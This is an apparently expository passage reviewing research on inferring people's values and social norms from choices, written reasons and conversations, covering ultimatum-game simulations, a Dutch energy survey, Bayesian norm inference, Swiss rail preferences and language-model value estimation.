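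Manski argues that stated and actual choices also differ because researchers usually describe an imaginary situation incompletely, so people answer without information they would have in the real one. They may then be unsure what they would do, and a single answer doesn't show that uncertainty. In one poll he describes, a respondent said they would vote for George W. Bush if the election were held that day, but put the chance of actually voting for him at only 40%. Manski therefore suggests asking people for the probability of each choice.

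Questions about past rounds are especially incomplete, because a different reply would have changed what happened next. The simulated proposer from the earlier example, with a value demand of 631 and a *vw* of 0.5, asks for 645 at a norm demand of 659, after responders have accepted 602 and refused 716. The profiling agent's question is what she would ask for if the first responder had refused. To predict her answer, the agent reverses that reply and keeps the second, which lowers the norm demand to 551 and gives a prediction of 591.

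But if the first responder had refused, the proposer would have asked for 591 in the second round, not 716. A human proposer might notice this and imagine that the second responder would have accepted 591. That puts the norm demand at about 597, so she might answer that she would now ask for 614. The program would treat this as her response to a norm demand of 551 and estimate that she gives her values a weight of 71% instead of 50%, even though she followed the formula perfectly. To avoid this error, the observer would have to describe the whole imaginary history to her, including the demand for 716 that she would not have made.

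She may also misremember what seemed normal in the third round, because she has since seen how later responders replied. People who know how something turned out often misremember what they expected beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If her memory has shifted towards what she believes now, her answer will differ too little from her current demand, and the program will underestimate how much norms influence her.

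A number in the question can have the opposite effect. Manski reviews experiments on anchoring, in which hearing a number pulls people's estimates of another quantity toward it, especially if they know little about the subject. Suppose a proposer ignores norms and always demands 650. The program has seen her demand 650 when the norm demand was 600, and it asks what she would demand if a responder had accepted 720, which would raise the norm demand to 760. If hearing 720 raises her answer to 682, the program will infer that the norm accounts for 20% of her demands.

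An observer could avoid several of these problems by asking about a reply before the responder gives it. In the first round, the proposer above demands 602. Before she learns the reply, the observer asks her to choose her next demand for each case, and she chooses 716 if the responder accepts and 591 if he refuses. One of these becomes her actual demand, so she has a reason to answer carefully. She also doesn't have to remember anything or imagine a different past.

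In the simulation, this pair of answers is enough to find both numbers. An acceptance would put the norm demand at 801 and a refusal at 551. Her demand changes by 125 when the norm demand changes by 250, so her values have a weight of 50%, and her value demand is (716 − 0.5 × 801) / 0.5 = 631. The two possible norm demands are 250 apart whatever she asks for in the first round. Later in the game the gap is smaller, because it is only half the distance between the highest accepted and the lowest rejected demand, so the observer should ask early.

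This is the strategy method applied to proposers, and it has similar weaknesses. A proposer may plan to lower her demand after a refusal and then become stubborn when someone actually refuses. A single reply may also change a person's idea of the norm much less than it does in the simulation.

Asking these questions may change how someone plays. A proposer who has to plan for a refusal may start to worry about one and make more generous offers from then on. Bellemare and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about beliefs after the game, so their study doesn't show how large the effect would be. An experimenter could measure it by asking a random half of the proposers and comparing the two halves' later offers.

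## Computer models that infer norms and value priorities from human data

People often explain their choices in their own words, and an observer can infer values from these explanations as well as from the choices. Cavalcante Siebert, Jonker and van den Hoven, who worked on the 2020 simulation, later did this with colleagues using data from a Dutch survey. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) estimates how respondents ranked several values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) adds a method for choosing which respondents to question further.

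Researchers can test such a program by checking whether it predicts people's choices or whether it recovers their values. Predicting choices is the weaker test, because a program could predict every offer a player makes in the ultimatum game while mistaking her fear of refusal for a love of fairness. Testing recovery requires a separate measure of a person's values, usually answers to a questionnaire, which can also be wrong.

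### Choices and reasons in an energy survey

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a consultation on the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each divided 100 points among six options. Of these, 876 also explained at least one choice, which produced 3,229 written reasons. Four annotators marked the values they found in the reasons, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They intend each person's ranking of these values to apply only to energy policy, so the values are narrower than those that guide someone across many situations.

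To estimate values from choices, the researchers first decided which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mentioned it.

| Option | Average points | Relevant values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29 | All five |
| Residents do it themselves | 22 | All five |
| The market decides | 9 | Cost, leadership, cooperation |
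| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15 | Cost, nature |
| Energy storage | 13 | Cost, nature, self-determination |
| Becoming a major energy supplier | 5 | Cost, nature, cooperation |

A value's score is the total points a person gave to the options it is relevant to. Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the municipality and 40 to large-scale generation. Cost and nature each score 100 because they are relevant to both options, while leadership, cooperation and self-determination each score 60 because they are relevant only to the first of the two.

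This method can produce only some of the possible rankings. Cost is relevant to every option, so it scores 100 for everybody and always comes first or joint first. Leadership can never rank above cooperation, because cooperation is relevant to every option that leadership is relevant to. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature. The method also ignores how often people mention a value. People mention leadership in 349 of their reasons for letting the municipality lead and self-determination in only 35, but both values receive all of the option's points.

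Estimating values from reasons is simpler. The program counts how many times a person's reasons mention each value and ranks the values accordingly.

### When choices and reasons conflict

Suppose the participant explains her 60 points for the municipality by writing that somebody has to take charge. This reason implies that leadership matters most to her, although her choices rank it below cost and nature. The researchers give precedence to the reason, so their program treats cost and nature as irrelevant to her choice of this option and subtracts the 60 points from both. That leaves cost and nature at 40, while the other three values stay at 60. The program then breaks the tie using her reasons, and leadership comes first because she mentioned it but not cooperation or self-determination.

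Her final ranking is leadership first, then cooperation and self-determination tied, then cost and nature tied. Cooperation now ranks above cost, which is odd because she mentioned neither. This happens because the program removes only values that had ranked above the one she mentioned.

Reasons for different options can also conflict. If she cites leadership for one option and self-determination for another, each value seems to outrank the other. The program then assumes that each value mattered only for the option where she mentioned it. When the researchers combine the steps, they deal with these conflicts first, then with conflicts between reasons and choices, and then with ties.

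The precedence of reasons comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason for action when it is relevant. Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice, who values online privacy but may still post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if she never considers privacy when deciding what to do, she probably doesn't value it.

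One objection is that people may not know why they chose as they did. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions rather than reasoning. Liscio and colleagues answer that they aim to support public deliberation, in which people give reasons for their views, rather than to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a good answer for a municipality that wants to know which considerations residents endorse, but it is less helpful to an observer who wants to know what caused a choice.

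People also leave out what they take for granted. A participant who writes only that somebody has to take charge may consider it obvious that the municipality shouldn't waste money. The program would treat her silence about cost as evidence that cost didn't influence her.

### How well the rankings matched human judgment

To test the rankings, two evaluators familiar with the survey read participants' choices and reasons. They then judged which of two values mattered more to the participant, or whether both mattered equally. They made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers removed those where an evaluator couldn't tell. Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same participant in 269 cases, and they agreed in only 122 (45%). Their kappa score was 0.247, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

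On the 122 agreed comparisons, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices alone. The 2022 paper reported 3.31 times for the same number of comparisons. Its table listed cooperation as a relevant value for large-scale generation, although only 17 reasons mentioned it and the rule requires 20. The later paper corrects this error, which may explain some of the difference.

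Handling conflicts therefore improved the estimates, but those based on choices alone were poor. A 2.64-fold improvement means that they matched at most 38% of the answers, since no method can match more than 100%. Picking one of the three possible answers at random would match about a third. The researchers had also selected pairs of values on which their methods disagreed, so the improvement would probably be smaller for pairs chosen at random.

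Using reasons alone worked nearly as well as the combined method. Both had an advantage because the evaluators read the same reasons as the annotators. If a participant misunderstood her own motives, the evaluators and the program would probably make the same mistake. The study therefore measures agreement with informed outsiders. It does not predict choices or test whether participants would recognise the values the program inferred as their own.

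### Choosing whom to question

Annotators can't read every reason in a large consultation, so Liscio and colleagues trained a Dutch language model to recognise the five values. With all the training data, it had an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the annotators' labels that it found. The researchers wanted to improve the model by asking a few participants whether it had labelled their reasons correctly.

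Their program questions the people whose choices and reasons seem to conflict the most. It measures the distance between the two rankings of the five values by comparing each pair of values. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put the two values in opposite order, and 1 if only one ranking has them tied. There are ten pairs, so the distance can be at most 20. The distance is 10 for the participant who wrote about taking charge, compared with a survey average of 8.

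The researchers simulated the questioning with data they already had. They first trained the model on reasons from 10% of the available participants. In each of five further rounds, the program picked 39 more people, and the researchers supplied the annotators' existing labels for those people's reasons. They compared this strategy with picking people at random and with picking the texts for which the model's predictions were least certain.

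All three strategies did about equally well. The language model improved quickly with each and came close to its best score after training on about 30% of the reasons. The estimated value rankings improved at a similar rate. With about 15% of the reasons, the strategies that picked people gave slightly better rankings than the one that picked uncertain texts, but the difference was too small to support a firm conclusion.

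A large distance doesn't always indicate a real conflict. If a participant's choices rank all five values without ties but her reasons mention none of them, her reasons leave all ten pairs tied and the distance is 10, which is above the average. The program would question her before many people whose reasons clearly contradict their choices. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy tended to select people who had written less than average, and who therefore gave the model less text to learn from.

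In the 2020 simulation, by contrast, well-chosen questions resolved most of the ambiguity that remained after ten rounds. Several differences could explain why a similar gain didn't appear in the survey:

- An answer in the simulation ruled out explanations of one proposer's behaviour. An answer in the survey mostly taught a language model to read, and almost any participant's text could help with that.
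- The profiling agent knew the formula behind each demand, so it could calculate which question would change the norm most. The survey program had no such formula and could only look for disagreement between two rough estimates.
- The simulation compared counterfactual questions with watching and with further play, but not with counterfactual questions chosen at random. Some of its gain may have come from asking about the past at all, and not from choosing the best round to ask about.

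The measure of success was also different. Nobody knows the survey participants' true rankings, so Liscio and colleagues measured how quickly each strategy approached the rankings that their own method produced with all the training data. A strategy that did better on this measure would save annotators work but wouldn't necessarily bring the rankings closer to what people value.

### Inferring a norm from several people

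The survey methods treat each person separately and don't address where her priorities come from. Observing several people can help distinguish values from norms, because people in a group share its norms but may differ in their values. For example, one person who passes up an easy profit may have a personal reason, but a norm is a more likely explanation if everyone in the group does the same.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, turn this idea into a model of how people recognise norms in an unfamiliar place. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each explanation and raises or lowers it according to how well the explanation predicts what the observer sees:

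P(norm | actions) = P(norm) × P(actions | norm) / P(actions).

Suppose an observer visits an unfamiliar group whose members play the dictator game. Before watching, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the group has a norm of sharing. He also thinks that 30% of people value fairness so much that they always share. The rest share only if there is a norm, and then only 80% of the time.

If there is a norm, the chance that a given person shares is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Without one, it is 0.3. After one person shares, the probability of a norm is therefore

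0.2 × 0.86 / (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.42.

The table continues the calculation for more people and also gives the probability that the first person values fairness.

| People observed, all of whom share | Probability of a norm | Probability that the first person values fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 42% | 73% |
| 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 3 | 85% | 44% |
| 5 | 98% | 36% |

After seeing only the first person share, the observer has good reason to think that she values fairness. When the observer then sees others share too, a norm becomes the more likely explanation of her behaviour, and the probability that she values fairness falls almost to its initial level.

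If a sixth person keeps all the money, which is five times as likely without a norm, the probability of a norm falls from 98% to 91%. Suppose a bystander then scolds him, and people scold in such cases 50% of the time if there is a norm and 10% of the time if there isn't. The scolding is five times as likely with a norm, so the probability returns to 98%.

The calculation assumes that people's values are independent of each other. If everybody in the group grew up with the same strong concern for fairness, they would all share even without a norm, and the observer would wrongly conclude that there is one. To allow for this, he would have to consider a third explanation, that most of the group values fairness. Watching more people share would not distinguish this explanation from a norm, so he would need to see the same people somewhere the norm doesn't apply.

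### Testing the model on people's judgments

Tan and Ong tested their model with 200 Americans, who read two illustrated stories. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the second, Avery drops a piece of paper in the street, and Darcy either objects or stays silent. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed, that each character wanted the tray returned or the paper dropped, and that each would act in a certain way.

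Some participants gave their opinions before seeing what the characters did, or estimated how people would act with and without a norm. The researchers put these answers into the model to predict how other groups would judge the norm and the characters' desires after seeing the characters' actions. This is a fair test because the researchers didn't fit the model to those judgments.

They compared three versions of the model. In the first, a norm influences both what people want and what they do. In the second, it influences only what they do, as in the example with the dictator game. In the third, it influences actions only by changing what people want. They also tried leaving out norms or desires. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and participants' average judgments.

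| Version of the model | Returning a tray | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect only actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

As the model predicts, participants thought a norm was less likely when someone broke it, and more likely again when another person objected. But no version of the model was clearly best based on the correlations. The first did best for littering but worst of the three for the tray, where a model without norms did equally well. Tan and Ong prefer the first version partly because participants said directly that a norm would change both what the characters wanted and what they did.

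This preference matters to an observer who wants to separate values from norms. If a norm changes what people want, someone who has lived with it for years may want to follow it even when nobody expects her to. Her behaviour would then appear to express a personal value, and in a sense it would express one.

The experiment shows how people reason about norms, but not whether their conclusions are right. Bailey and Casey are fictional, so there are no true values to recover and no real choices to predict. Each story has only one person who can follow the norm and one who can enforce it, so the experiment doesn't test how belief in a norm grows when several people do the same thing. Many participants were certain from the start that the norms existed, which left little room for their belief to rise. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a more unusual setting.

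### Learning priorities from travel choices

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) look for groups of people with similar priorities. They use a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each chose nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. They assume that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money, and comfort. Their program learns how well each route serves each value, sorts the travellers into groups, and finds one set of weights for the three values in each group.

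With a single set of weights for everybody, the program reproduced 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. With a separate set for each of three groups, it reproduced 84.5%, which is about one more correct choice for every three travellers. The groups were about 262 travellers who cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 who cared mostly about time, and 38 who cared mostly about money.

The study measures how well the program accounts for choices, and does not test whether it recovers values. The researchers defined saving time and saving money themselves, but left the definition of comfort partly to the program. They specified that a route with fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains is more comfortable. If a route was better in only one of these respects, which happened in 28% of the comparisons, the program was free to determine which route was more comfortable. With a single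 group, it put nearly all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it used this freedom to its advantage, in which case "comfort" partly means whatever made the travellers' choices easiest to explain.

The purposes of the trips, which the program hadn't used, suggest that the groups are real. Business trips made up 23% of the trips in the group that cared about time, compared with 9% overall. Shopping trips made up 16% in the group that cared about money, compared with 8% overall. But these differences also raise doubt about whether the program found values. Someone travelling to a meeting at her employer's expense has good reason to prefer a fast, expensive train, and may choose the cheapest one at the weekend. To find out whether she values time, the researchers would have to observe her on several kinds of trip.

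Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of decisions. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. It is harder to tell which value guides a driver in the driving task because the values are correlated. For example, one route may serve several of them at once. Neither test involved human values, so the results can't show whether the method would recover them.

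### Inferring values from conversations

Researchers can use language models to look for values in ordinary conversation, which covers many parts of people's lives. In *Value Faces* (2026), several models read a person's conversations and rate how strongly the person expresses each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 5. A model can also answer that there is no evidence, because a conversation about train times, for example, may reveal nothing about tradition or power. The models typically agreed within one point, but two people who picked ratings at random would be that close 52% of the time. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they have inferred anyone's values correctly.

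*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared a model's conclusions about people's values with their own reports. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Its instructions were to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants also answered Schwartz's 57-question survey about 19 values. A model then read each person's chats and answered the same questions on their behalf.

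The model's answers agreed moderately with participants' own. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The researchers also showed participants two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's. If the charts had been equally convincing, a majority that large for participants' own answers would occur only about 2% of the time. This part of the study measures how well the model recovers people's values, as far as a questionnaire can reveal them.

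A second experiment tested whether a model could answer questions on the participants' behalf. The model answered five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, in four ways. Participants rated how much each answer resembled them without knowing how the model had produced it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100%.

| What the model based its answers on | Average rating |
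|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire | 73% |
| Nothing about the person | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's values | 35% |

The chats were about as useful as the questionnaire, although participants weren't asked about their values in them. But chats also reveal how someone writes, and participants often found the answers based on the questionnaire too general, so some of the higher rating may reflect a familiar writing style. The test is also closer to predicting what people would say than what they would do. Yun and colleagues stress that they study how people perceive the model's understanding, and that a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer seem right.

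In a conversation, as in a game in which the norm never changes, a model can learn only from the situations that come up. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model's impression of her would come entirely from her job. Only 6% of the topics the model identified were about culture, which may be one reason it underestimated tradition. Asking her how she celebrates holidays with her family might correct this, but a longer conversation about work wouldn't.
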